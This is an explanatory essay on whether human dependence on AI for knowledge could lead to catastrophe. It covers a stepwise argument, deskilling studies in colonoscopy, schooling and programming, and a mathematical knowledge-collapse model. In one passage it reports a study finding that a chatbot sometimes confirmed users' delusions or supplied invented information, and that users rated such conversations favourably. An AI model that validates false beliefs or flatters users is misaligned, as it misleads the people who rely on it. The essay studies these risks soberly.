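# Dependence on AI for knowledge: how remote its existential risks are, and how to weigh them against present harms

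## The argument from dependence to catastrophe, step by step

People, organisations or whole societies depend on artificial intelligence (AI) for knowledge when they can no longer do, check or quickly relearn some intellectual task without an AI system. This dependence became a practical question after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and people began asking such systems the questions they had earlier put to search engines, books and colleagues.

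Some writers think this dependence could end in a catastrophe, perhaps one from which humanity would never recover. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Will superstupidity be as dangerous as superintelligence* warned that "reliance may slip easily into dependence", and wondered whether the existential risk might lie in the resulting loss of skill rather than in machines taking over the world. Others think such an outcome is too remote to justify diverting attention from the harm AI does to people now. To judge between these views, we first need to define some terms. It also helps to split the argument into premises, because its critics reject different ones.

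### How a society comes to know things

A knowledge system is the people, institutions and tools a society uses to take in, check, combine, pass on and discard knowledge. Medicine has an unusually visible one. Suppose a doctor on a hospital ward notices that a patient taking two common drugs together has developed a dangerous heart rhythm. She records it in the notes, asks colleagues about it, and publishes a short case report. The knowledge is still weak, because it rests on one patient who might have fallen ill anyway. A second hospital goes through its records and finds eleven similar patients. A third finds none and publishes that too. Researchers then compare thousands of patients on both drugs with thousands on only one, reviewers point out flaws in the analysis, and a committee changes the prescribing guideline. A few years later, the editors of a textbook add a one-sentence warning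 and drop an older paragraph that recommended the combination. A student learns the warning for an exam and later, as a young doctor on another ward, stops a prescription that would have combined the two drugs.

That young doctor has never heard of the first patient and does not need to. She learned general knowledge, the shared principles and facts that anyone can use, rather than the details of one case. This knowledge stays good only because new cases keep adding to it and several people along the way could reject bad claims. One might call this cycle a society's knowledge metabolism, since removing bad material matters as much as taking in new material.

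Other parts of society work similarly. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give the example of a price, which compresses a vast amount of detail about production into one number that buyers can act on without understanding that detail. They describe such summaries as useful but "lossy", meaning that they leave out detail that can't be recovered from them. They group large AI models with markets, bureaucracies and print as technologies that let people draw on what others have already worked out.

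In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind expect AI to take a more active part. They describe "epistemic agents", systems that pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and change the shared stock of knowledge in the process. They foresee, among other roles, AI scientists that run their own experiments and AI archivists that reorganise the record and so influence what stays easy to find. This matters for the story on the ward because a library comes in only near the end, between the textbook and the student, whereas an AI agent could write up the notes, search the records, review the paper, draft the guideline and then teach the student. A person used to be able to object at each of those steps.

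### Use, reliance and dependence

Marchal and colleagues start from a point the philosopher John Hardwig made in 1985. No one has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone relies on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts. This reliance is therefore not in itself a sign of trouble.

Whether people use a tool, rely on it or depend on it is determined by who could still do the task without it, who could still tell a good result from a bad one, and how long the others would need to learn. People merely use the tool if they would manage nearly as well without it. They rely on it if they would be slower and make more mistakes, but could still do the work, check it, or soon relearn it. They depend on it if they could do none of these three things.

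Pocket calculators are an example of reliance. Without them, most adults would do long division badly, but they would still see that 19 times 21 cannot be 4,000, and a motivated adult could relearn the method from any school textbook within days. Satellite navigation is a harder case. A driver who has always followed the spoken instructions may have no picture of the city and no idea how to plan a route across it. Road signs still expose the worst mistakes, and map-reading takes hours to learn, provided that someone still makes maps. Relearning depends on materials and teachers, and these can disappear while everyone remains confident of being able to relearn.

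If a chatbot that reads patients' notes and drafts diagnoses became unavailable, a consultant who had practised for twenty years before it arrived would work longer days. A doctor who had trained with it from the first year might recognise a sensible draft without being able to write one, or might not even recognise one. Closing that gap would take years on the wards under somebody who can already diagnose. The patient never had the skill and needs a doctor with or without the chatbot.

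Checking a machine's work can take nearly as much knowledge as doing the work oneself. In *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, a working note on education, Matuschak gives the example of an AI model that translates a program between two programming languages. While the model makes mistakes, its user must understand both languages to supervise it. He also calls this situation "parochial", since a better model would get the translation right. He thinks the need for human knowledge should last longer on ill-defined problems such as urban planning or public policy, where people often find out what they want only by doing the work. Losing a skill that a machine performs reliably may do very little harm, so the worry about dependence has to be about skills that people still need in order to notice when the machine is wrong, or to carry on when it is unavailable.

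The test also gives different results at different scales. A hospital can depend on a diagnostic system even if several of its doctors do not, because its staffing assumes the system's speed and those few doctors could not see all the patients. Conversely, most drivers cannot repair a gearbox, but this hardly matters because they can take the car to a garage. A society depends on AI for a task only when too few people anywhere could do it, check it or teach it in the time available, which a survey of individuals cannot establish.

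### What would count as a catastrophe

A global catastrophe is very great harm across much of the world from which humanity could recover. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) sets out the two best-known definitions of an existential catastrophe, by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Bostrom defines it as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves treats the two as essentially equivalent. Neither requires everyone to die. One of Greaves's examples is a war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, after which advanced technological civilisation never returns. If a loss of knowledge could ever be an existential catastrophe, it would probably resemble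 this example.

"Potential" is a vague word, and Greaves proposes to replace it with expected value, the average of the possible values of the future, each weighted by its probability. Write E(V) for the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, E(V | C) for its expected value given some event C, and E(V | X) for its expected value given immediate and painless extinction. In the simplest version, C is an existential catastrophe if

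E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)]

where α is a large fraction; Greaves mentions 90 percent and 50 percent as reasonable choices. (A refinement of the formula ensures that merely discovering a catastrophe does not count as another one.) Suppose that a collapse of medical, agricultural and engineering knowledge left a 40 percent chance of full recovery and otherwise a future as bad as extinction. It would destroy 60 percent of what extinction would destroy, so it would qualify with α at 50 percent and fail to qualify at 90. "Permanent", then, need not mean that recovery is strictly impossible. Greaves counts as an existential catastrophe a world dictatorship that its subjects have a 1 percent chance of overthrowing.

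Scholars disagree about whether a slow decline can count as a catastrophe. Ord uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller harms can also accumulate and weaken society until a modest shock causes irreversible collapse.

*Existential risk factor*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, follows Ord in defining a risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. A security factor lowers it. The same idea applies to lesser disasters and to anything that makes a disaster harder to survive. For example, if a country's epidemiologists could no longer trace a new disease without AI, that would not itself be a catastrophe, but it would make a pandemic harder to survive if the AI systems failed during it.

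Dependence is also a diffuse risk that builds up through small contributions by many people over many years, with no single event or culprit. A student who lets a chatbot write one essay adds about as much to it as one car journey adds to climate change.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous here. Kasirzadeh separates four uses: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Someone who calls dependence an existential risk usually means that it is a possible cause of catastrophe, which can be true even if a critic is right that the probability is tiny.

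### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. People, institutions and societies are becoming more dependent on AI for knowledge.
2. This dependence erodes their ability to produce and check knowledge.
3. The erosion does not correct itself.
4. It can lead to a catastrophe.
5. The loss would be permanent.

The evidence for growing dependence so far consists mostly of figures on use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half use chatbots, and about a quarter do so daily. Roughly four in ten adults use them to search for information, and 38 percent of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, so some people who don't use chatbots still get answers from AI. A third of adults used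 chatbots in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), although the wording of the question has changed since.

The direction is the same elsewhere. In the six countries that the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers, weekly use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material on request) rose from 18 to 34 percent in a year, and seeking information became the main use, at 24 percent a week. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and outside work they mostly ask it for information and clarification. People also use ChatGPT for tutoring, which makes up about a tenth of all messages to it, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

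Doctors have taken up AI faster than the public. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians. Of those who answered the question, 72 percent had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024. (The survey's headline figure of 81 percent includes physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) The most common application was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39 percent, up from 13 percent two years earlier. Only 17 percent used AI to assist with diagnosis. So far, doctors have mostly used AI in place of textbooks, and it has not replaced their own judgement of the case.

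These findings show that AI use is growing fast, and a society cannot come to depend on a tool it does not use. But the researchers asked people what they do with AI and did not test what they could do without it. Many people also still hardly use it. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts use at 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population in the first quarter of the year, up from 16.3 percent the quarter before, with 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3 percent in the United States. The American figure is well below Pew's, which suggests that estimates depend heavily on what counts as use.

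The claim that dependence erodes ability is causal, so the proper test is experiments on skill loss. Physicians already suspect it is true. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88 percent had at least mild concern about AI leading to loss of skill. While 70 percent were very or somewhat concerned for current students and residents, only 28 percent were as concerned about their own skills. Vanity may explain some of that gap, but some of it makes sense, because a trainee who hands over a task early may never acquire a skill that an older colleague would only get out of practice at.

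History partly supports both sides on whether the erosion corrects itself. Farrell and colleagues point out that earlier information technologies also raised justified fears of misinformation and homogenised culture, and that societies responded with new institutions: editors, peer review and libel law for print, deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. An optimist can expect the same again. But Farrell and colleagues add that these institutions came from "concerted and sustained efforts" and did not emerge on their own. Those efforts required people who could see what was going wrong. The older pattern may be a good guide if enough such people remain, in universities or among the many who still do not use AI, but it is a poor one if dependence thins out their numbers. The premise therefore depends more on how many of them remain than on how much skill the average user loses.

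The claim that erosion can lead to catastrophe has a strong form and a weaker one. In the strong form, the loss of knowledge is itself the disaster, because a society that can no longer maintain its medicine, farming or power supply breaks down, or because people gradually lose their influence over institutions that AI runs for them. In the weaker form, the loss is a risk factor, and the disaster is a war or an epidemic that a more capable society would have contained. The weaker form is much easier to defend. For the last premise, the strong form requires that the lost knowledge can never be recovered, which is hard to establish while books, laboratories and teachers survive. The weaker form requires only that the war or epidemic does permanent damage, even if people could have relearned everything within a generation of peace.

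### The claim that present harms come first

The opposing claim combines a judgement of fact, that a catastrophe from dependence is remote, with a judgement of priority, that people harmed by AI today should therefore come first. "Remote" can mean improbable, distant in time, or separated from its cause by many steps, and critics do not always make clear which they mean. Present harms are easier to identify. Kasirzadeh's list includes systems that discriminate, leak personal data, spread falsehoods or put people under mass surveillance.

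Kasirzadeh observes that researchers have tended to separate the two kinds of danger by how far the damage would spread and whether anyone could recover from it. The separation has sometimes been sharp. In 2023, after leaving Google to speak openly about existential risk, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher. He did not regard hers as "existentially serious". Farrell and colleagues, by contrast, argue that talk of superintelligent machines "actively distracts from the real problems" of existing technology.

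Their complaint does not fully apply to dependence, because the five-premise argument requires only ordinary chatbots and a great many people who stop practising what the chatbots do for them. Farrell and colleagues list among the urgent questions whether large models will reinforce or undermine "the social institutions of human discovery", which is close to the worry about eroded knowledge. Someone can share their impatience with speculation about superintelligence and still take the first three premises seriously. The disagreement over priority is then mainly about the last two premises, which have the weakest evidence and the highest stakes.

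## What AI use does to individual skill

The claim that dependence erodes people's ability to produce and check knowledge is the easiest of the five premises to test by experiment. Researchers have given schoolchildren, programmers, doctors and paid volunteers an AI system, then taken it away to see how well they manage alone. The results vary a good deal, partly because people can do badly without a tool for several reasons.

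### Lost, unlearned and redirected skill

An experienced doctor who leaves electrocardiograms to software may lose the skill of reading them, and a trainee who has always had the software may never learn it. Another doctor may shift his effort from reading electrocardiograms to talking to patients, so that he reads them less carefully than he used to but becomes much better at taking a medical history.

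Practice can probably restore a lost skill, but a skill that was never learned has to be taught. The doctor who talks to his patients may need no help, provided the software is good and somebody else would notice if it went wrong.

Researchers need different studies to tell these cases apart. To detect lost skills, they have to test the same people without the tool before and after they start using it. To detect skills that people never learned, they have to compare learners who had AI with similar learners who did not, and test both groups without it, preferably after a delay. To detect redirected effort, they also have to measure what people did with the time they saved, which few researchers do.

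Tests that people take while using AI cannot settle how it affects their skill. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of the evidence, relies on an old distinction in psychology between performance (how well people do while practising) and learning (what they can still do later and under changed conditions). The two can move in opposite directions, because people often remember more when practice is harder.

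### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. After that, the AI was on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

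In the three months before they began using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). In the three months after, when working without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent). This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

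If this was a loss of skill, doctors with an average of 28 years' experience would have lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months, while still doing almost half of their examinations without AI. Forgetting seems an unlikely explanation for such a fast decline. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI.

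Heavier workloads may also explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for other patients, and the four centres went from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors with more patients may hurry and so miss more. The obvious way to check is withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers this gap important and suspects that differences between the two groups of patients also remain. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

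Even when using the AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients. This is below their unaided rate before the AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Either haste that made every examination worse or doctors looking less hard could explain this result, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

A later trial did not find the same loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent of examinations in the three phases, and neither later phase differed significantly from the first. The odds ratio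 between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so the trial could have missed a modest loss. The Polish study's odds ratio of 0.69 falls just outside that range, though the comparison is uncertain because the two studies counted different growths.

Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. In that case the Polish doctors relied on the AI but did not depend on it, because they could soon have recovered their skill. But the experienced Norwegians did no better with the AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the tool and made little use of it, in which case it would have had little effect on their skill.

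In *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez still classed the Polish finding as a "signal". A signal is a result that can suggest a hypothesis but not establish it, because it comes from a single study or from a design open to confounding. That grade seems right, and the Norwegian trial gives no reason to raise it.

### People who are still learning

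The evidence on learners is stronger because several researchers randomly assigned people to use AI. In the largest school trial, by Bastani and colleagues (2025) and summarised by Fan, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but in a later exam without AI, its users scored 17 percent lower than students who had practised without AI. Students with the hint version did 127 percent better in practice and showed no detectable deficit in the exam, though Fan reports no comparable gain there either. The harm therefore came from how the chatbot helped, and giving the same model a set of instructions was enough to reduce it.

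Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them knew. There were 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, according to InfoQ (2026). Half had an AI assistant, and everyone took a quiz afterwards. Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, reports that the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. The averages were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.738; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). The AI group gained little or no speed. Its median time was about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

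The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer most needs for checking code that an AI has written. Anthropic, the AI company that Shen and Tamkin work at or with, says in its own account of the trial that people will still need the skill to catch AI's errors. The developers without AI ran into more errors of their own, and The Decoder reports that dealing with these apparently helped them understand the library. Since nobody knew Trio beforehand, the trial shows that developers using AI learned less, but it can't show whether AI use erodes skills people already have.

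How developers used the assistant also seems to have mattered. InfoQ reports that those who asked the AI about concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But the developers chose how to use it, and the more curious ones may have both asked better questions and learned more.

Some learners gain from AI and keep the gain. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), again as summarised by Fan, 211 students took supervised tests without AI. Those who had previously had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from students who had asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use the assistant. In another trial in the same review, Kumar and colleagues (2026)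 had 968 adults practise responding to other people with empathy while an AI judged their attempts, and the participants improved by almost one standard deviation. But when Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

Whether people did the thinking themselves could explain most of these results. People tend to learn when they attempt the task and get hints, explanations or criticism, and tend not to when they receive finished answers. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation but not an established one, because researchers randomly assigned the type of help in three of the reviewed trials but did not control how much thinking people did in any trial.

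The findings on trainee doctors are harder to interpret. The seven inexperienced doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' trial found polyps in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after losing access to it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no better or worse than the first. This is reassuring about lost skill, but one would hope for trainees to improve over the roughly 17 months that passed, on average, between the first phase and the last. The trial had no group of trainees without AI, so nobody knows whether the seven would have improved more without it. Two of them also did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their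 own, but it covered only six people.

Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative data on learning outside the laboratory. Fan reports that they analysed 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that a chatbot can solve. Their scores fell on later supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, probably because many students were submitting answers they could not have produced themselves. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes in those years may have contributed, but a general decline in schooling would not easily explain why the two kinds of score moved in opposite directions.

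### Giving up sooner

A person may keep a skill and become less willing to use it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on this question with 1,222 paid American volunteers recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

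Liu and colleagues noticed a flaw in this comparison. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could meet that threshold with the AI's help. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI. For the second experiment, they recruited 667 people and decided whom to exclude based on a short test that everyone took before anyone had AI. The gap shrank, with a solve rate of 71 percent in the AI group and 77 percent in the control group (Cohen's d of 0.20). The difference in skipping, 10 percent with AI against 7 percent without, was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment tested reading comprehension with 201 people, and the gap was wider again. The AI group solved 76 percent and skipped 8 percent, while the control group solved 89 percent and skipped 1 percent.

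The largest experiment found the smallest effect, a d of 0.20. If scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the control group would outscore a random person from the AI group about 56 times in 100.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Ready answers may not explain this gap, because people who used the AI differently may already have differed in ability or determination. The 37 people who reported not using the AI at all solved 89 percent, well above the control group, which had no AI. Merely having access to a chatbot would not have improved their fractions, so they were probably better at the task or more determined from the start, even though scores on the three easy problems beforehand did not differ significantly.

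People don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, so the experiments must mostly have captured a drop in effort, perhaps along with some missed practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. The volunteers lost no money by skipping a problem, so they had less reason to persist than a nurse working out a dose. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

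Newspapers gave more attention to an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who used electroencephalography (EEG) to record people's brain activity as they wrote essays. Participants who wrote with ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who wrote unaided, and most could not quote from their own essays afterwards. When they later had to write without AI, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call this weak evidence because the study was small and short, and because neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity indicates impairment. Someone who lets a machine write an essay does less thinking while it writes, and an EEG would register this whether or not the person could still write a good essay alone. The later unaided essays are more direct evidence about skill, but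 the small sample limits what anyone can conclude from them.

### Handing over judgement

Another worry is that people will stop forming their own judgements and do what the AI tells them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated how far each conversation might distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. In one recurring pattern, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them as written, and came back for the next one.

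Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, made up 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, people gave a thumbs-up to the worrying ones more often than to the average conversation, which is a problem for companies that train their models on such ratings.

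The low figure for software is weak evidence about skill. Sharma and colleagues treat help with technical tasks as harmless by definition, so their count would leave out a programmer who had Claude write every line and never learned Trio. They argue that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Their study shows that extreme deference is uncommon in a single conversation. But they rated each conversation separately and could not follow a user from month to month, so they could have missed a slow loss of competence in which no conversation looked alarming.

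People hand over work to AI much more often than moral judgement. In an Anthropic data set of 574,740 student conversations that Fan describes, about 47 percent were "direct", meaning the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. Some of these students may have been saving time on something they already knew how to do, and the data do not distinguish them from students who used AI instead of learning.

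### What people do with the time they save

The clearest finding about AI use at work is that people get more done. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), as reported by Kallel and El Louadi, found that customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved problems faster, with the largest gains among the less experienced. Turner (2026), in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, cites research on 4,867 software developers in which those with AI assistance completed 26 percent more tasks. But we can't tell from the speed of assisted work whether a new support agent who quickly matches an experienced one is learning from the assistant's suggestions or just passing them on to customers.

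Kallel and El Louadi warn against assuming that the effort people no longer spend on one task disappears. People who put it into harder problems could become more competent overall, even while they get worse at the task they handed over. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, point out that people have relied on writing and calculation aids for centuries, and often reorganised their mental work as a result without any general decline. They worry more about AI because it can also weigh evidence and recommend a decision, the work people used to move on to when a tool took over the routine part.

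None of the experiments above would have detected such a shift. If Liu and colleagues' volunteers had used the minutes they saved on fractions to think about something else, the final three problems would not have shown it. A fair test would follow people at work for months and measure both the skill they handed over and whatever they took up instead. Until someone does this, a fall in one unaided skill is weak evidence that people have become less capable overall. The optimistic case is weaker too, because no one has shown that people generally spend the time they save on anything harder.

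### From short studies to a society over decades

The randomised trials establish that AI can leave learners less able to do a task alone, even when it improves their work at the time, and that this is avoidable in some settings. But Fan concludes that none of the evidence supports claims about whole populations in either direction. The trials measure learning in at most about a thousand people, and the data sets with millions of conversations from general chatbots don't measure it. Many of the trials also have too few participants. In a review of 56 studies that Fan cites, only 21 percent met minimum standards of statistical power. Because journals are more likely to publish striking results, the true effects may be smaller than the published ones.

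We can't forecast AI's effect on skill in 2050 by simply scaling up the results of these trials. A small effect after ten minutes might grow with years of daily use or disappear by the next morning. Schools and employers will also react, for example by supervising more exams or buying AI tutors that give hints. Some AI companies already offer learning modes of this kind, though Fan found no evaluation published by mid-2026 of whether students learn more with them.

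Over decades, skills people never learn should matter more than skills they lose. Every doctor in the Polish study had learned the job long before the AI was introduced, and nearly all of them will have retired in thirty years. Their successors will have trained with AI, so a society could lose a skill without any individual getting worse at it. The American Medical Association's survey found that physicians were much more worried about trainees than about themselves, and experiments on learners partly support that concern.

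A small minority of people may be enough to check a society's AI systems. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 39 percent of participants given AI either asked it only for hints or clarifications or did not use it. If a similar share of each generation learned medicine or engineering thoroughly, that would be a far larger share than doctors and engineers have ever made up in any country. The danger would be greater if future specialists were the ones who skipped the practice, and the trials with junior programmers and trainee doctors are too small to rule that out.

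Researchers have hardly studied how long people would take to relearn a skill, which is the part of dependence that matters most for recovery. The Norwegian trial comes closest, since its doctors had to work without AI again, but they had used it for months, not for their whole careers. Fan proposes linking students' conversations with AI, with their consent, to later tests taken without it, and doing this across several courses. Such a study would need thousands of students to detect effects of the size one should expect in ordinary use. It would still leave out people who keep their skills but no longer share what they work out, such as programmers who now ask a chatbot the questions they used to ask in public.

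## When shared knowledge is no longer renewed: the knowledge-collapse model

When a programmer puts a question to a chatbot that he would once have asked on a public forum, he gets his answer and nobody else learns from it. The argument from dependence to catastrophe requires that such losses do not correct themselves. The most careful case for this comes from three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of them the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, set out a mathematical model in which each person gains by taking an AI's advice, and society's general knowledge nevertheless falls to zero. They call this knowledge collapse. (Peterson had already used the phrase for a narrowing of the knowledge in circulation, which is a different problem.)

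### One effort, two products

Every decision in the model has a general part and a personal part. A doctor, for example, has to understand how a disease works and find out what is wrong with her patient. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a correct view of the patient is useless to her without a correct view of the disease.

Learning about a patient takes effort, so a doctor makes only as much effort as her own treatment decision justifies. That effort also teaches her a little about the disease, which adds to the shared stock of knowledge. Likewise, an engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants his own system to work again. If he publishes the solution, it helps many later programmers but hardly helps him. The shared stock therefore grows only as a by-product of people solving their own problems.

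In the basic model, AI gives advice only on the personal part. The more accurate this advice, the less a person gains by investigating for herself, so she investigates less and contributes less to shared knowledge. Given what everyone else does, she is better off using the AI, but people who come later are worse off because they inherit less of that knowledge.

The loss of shared knowledge then discourages those people too. Examining a patient closely is worthwhile only if the doctor understands the disease well enough to use what she finds, so people make less effort when general knowledge is poor. This feedback can turn a decline into a collapse, but only under certain conditions.

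### Why fewer contributions need not mean collapse

Let X stand for the stock of general knowledge. Technically, X is the precision of people's beliefs about general matters, which is one divided by the variance of their error, so a larger X means smaller errors. In each period people add a contribution c. Meanwhile the world changes, as new diseases appear and software companies release new versions, and old knowledge goes out of date at a rate Σ². The stock in the next period follows from

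1/X(next) = 1/(X + c) + Σ²

If Σ² = 0.1, X is 5 and people contribute 5, the right-hand side is 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the next X is again 5. In the model, a belief is correct if it lies within a fixed distance of the truth. At X = 5, people are correct about general matters roughly 97 percent of the time.

Suppose that AI use cuts the contribution to 2 and holds it there. The stock falls to 4.1, then to 3.8, and settles near 3.6, where people are correct about 94 percent of the time. Even a contribution of 0.1, a fiftieth of the original amount, would keep the stock at about 0.95, where people are correct 67 percent of the time. Any constant contribution, however small, keeps the stock above zero.

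This is because a small stock needs very little upkeep. Setting X(next) equal to X gives the contribution that holds the stock steady:

c = Σ²X² / (1 − Σ²X)

The answer is 5 when X is 5, 0.11 when X is 1, and 0.001 when X is 0.1. Full collapse therefore requires contributions to shrink faster than upkeep as the stock shrinks.

In this equation, knowledge decays only because the world changes. If Σ² were zero, the stock of knowledge could never fall, even if nobody learned anything again. Human anatomy changes far more slowly than programming tools, so the equation implies that the danger is much greater in software than in anatomy. But it leaves out forgetting. A surgical technique can disappear when the last surgeon who knows it retires, even though the human body has not changed.

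### How strongly people respond

Whether contributions shrink fast enough to cause a collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage change in people's effort when the reward for a little more effort changes by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 4, lowering that reward by 1 percent reduces effort by about 4 percent.

Suppose the stock, X, is already low and then falls to a quarter of that level. The upkeep is roughly proportional to X² when X is small, so it falls to a sixteenth. The reward for effort depends on the chance of getting the general part right, which is roughly proportional to the square root of X, so the reward halves. With an elasticity of 2, halving the reward cuts effort to a quarter. That is more than the upkeep requires, so the stock grows back. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to a sixty-fourth, and the stock keeps falling. The dividing line is an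 elasticity of 4, where effort falls to a sixteenth, the same as the upkeep. In symbols, effort is proportional to X^(ε/2) and upkeep to X², where ε is the elasticity.

Below 4, then, any stock above zero, however small, grows back to a single stable level, so there is no trap. More accurate AI still lowers that level, which approaches zero as accuracy rises without limit but stays above zero at any finite accuracy.

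When the elasticity is above 4, the stock can have two stable outcomes, a healthy level and zero, with a threshold between them. In an invented example with an elasticity of 6, contributions from a small stock X are c = X³/k, where k rises with the accuracy of AI. (In the full model, contributions level off as the stock grows.) Σ² stays at 0.1, and k is 16 when there is no AI. The stock then settles at 8 if it starts above 2, but falls to zero if it starts below 2. If AI raises k to 24, the healthy level falls to 6 and the threshold rises to 4. At k = 25 they meet at 5, and above k = 25 the stock always falls to zero. A very small gain in accuracy can therefore reduce the long-run stock from more than 5 to zero.

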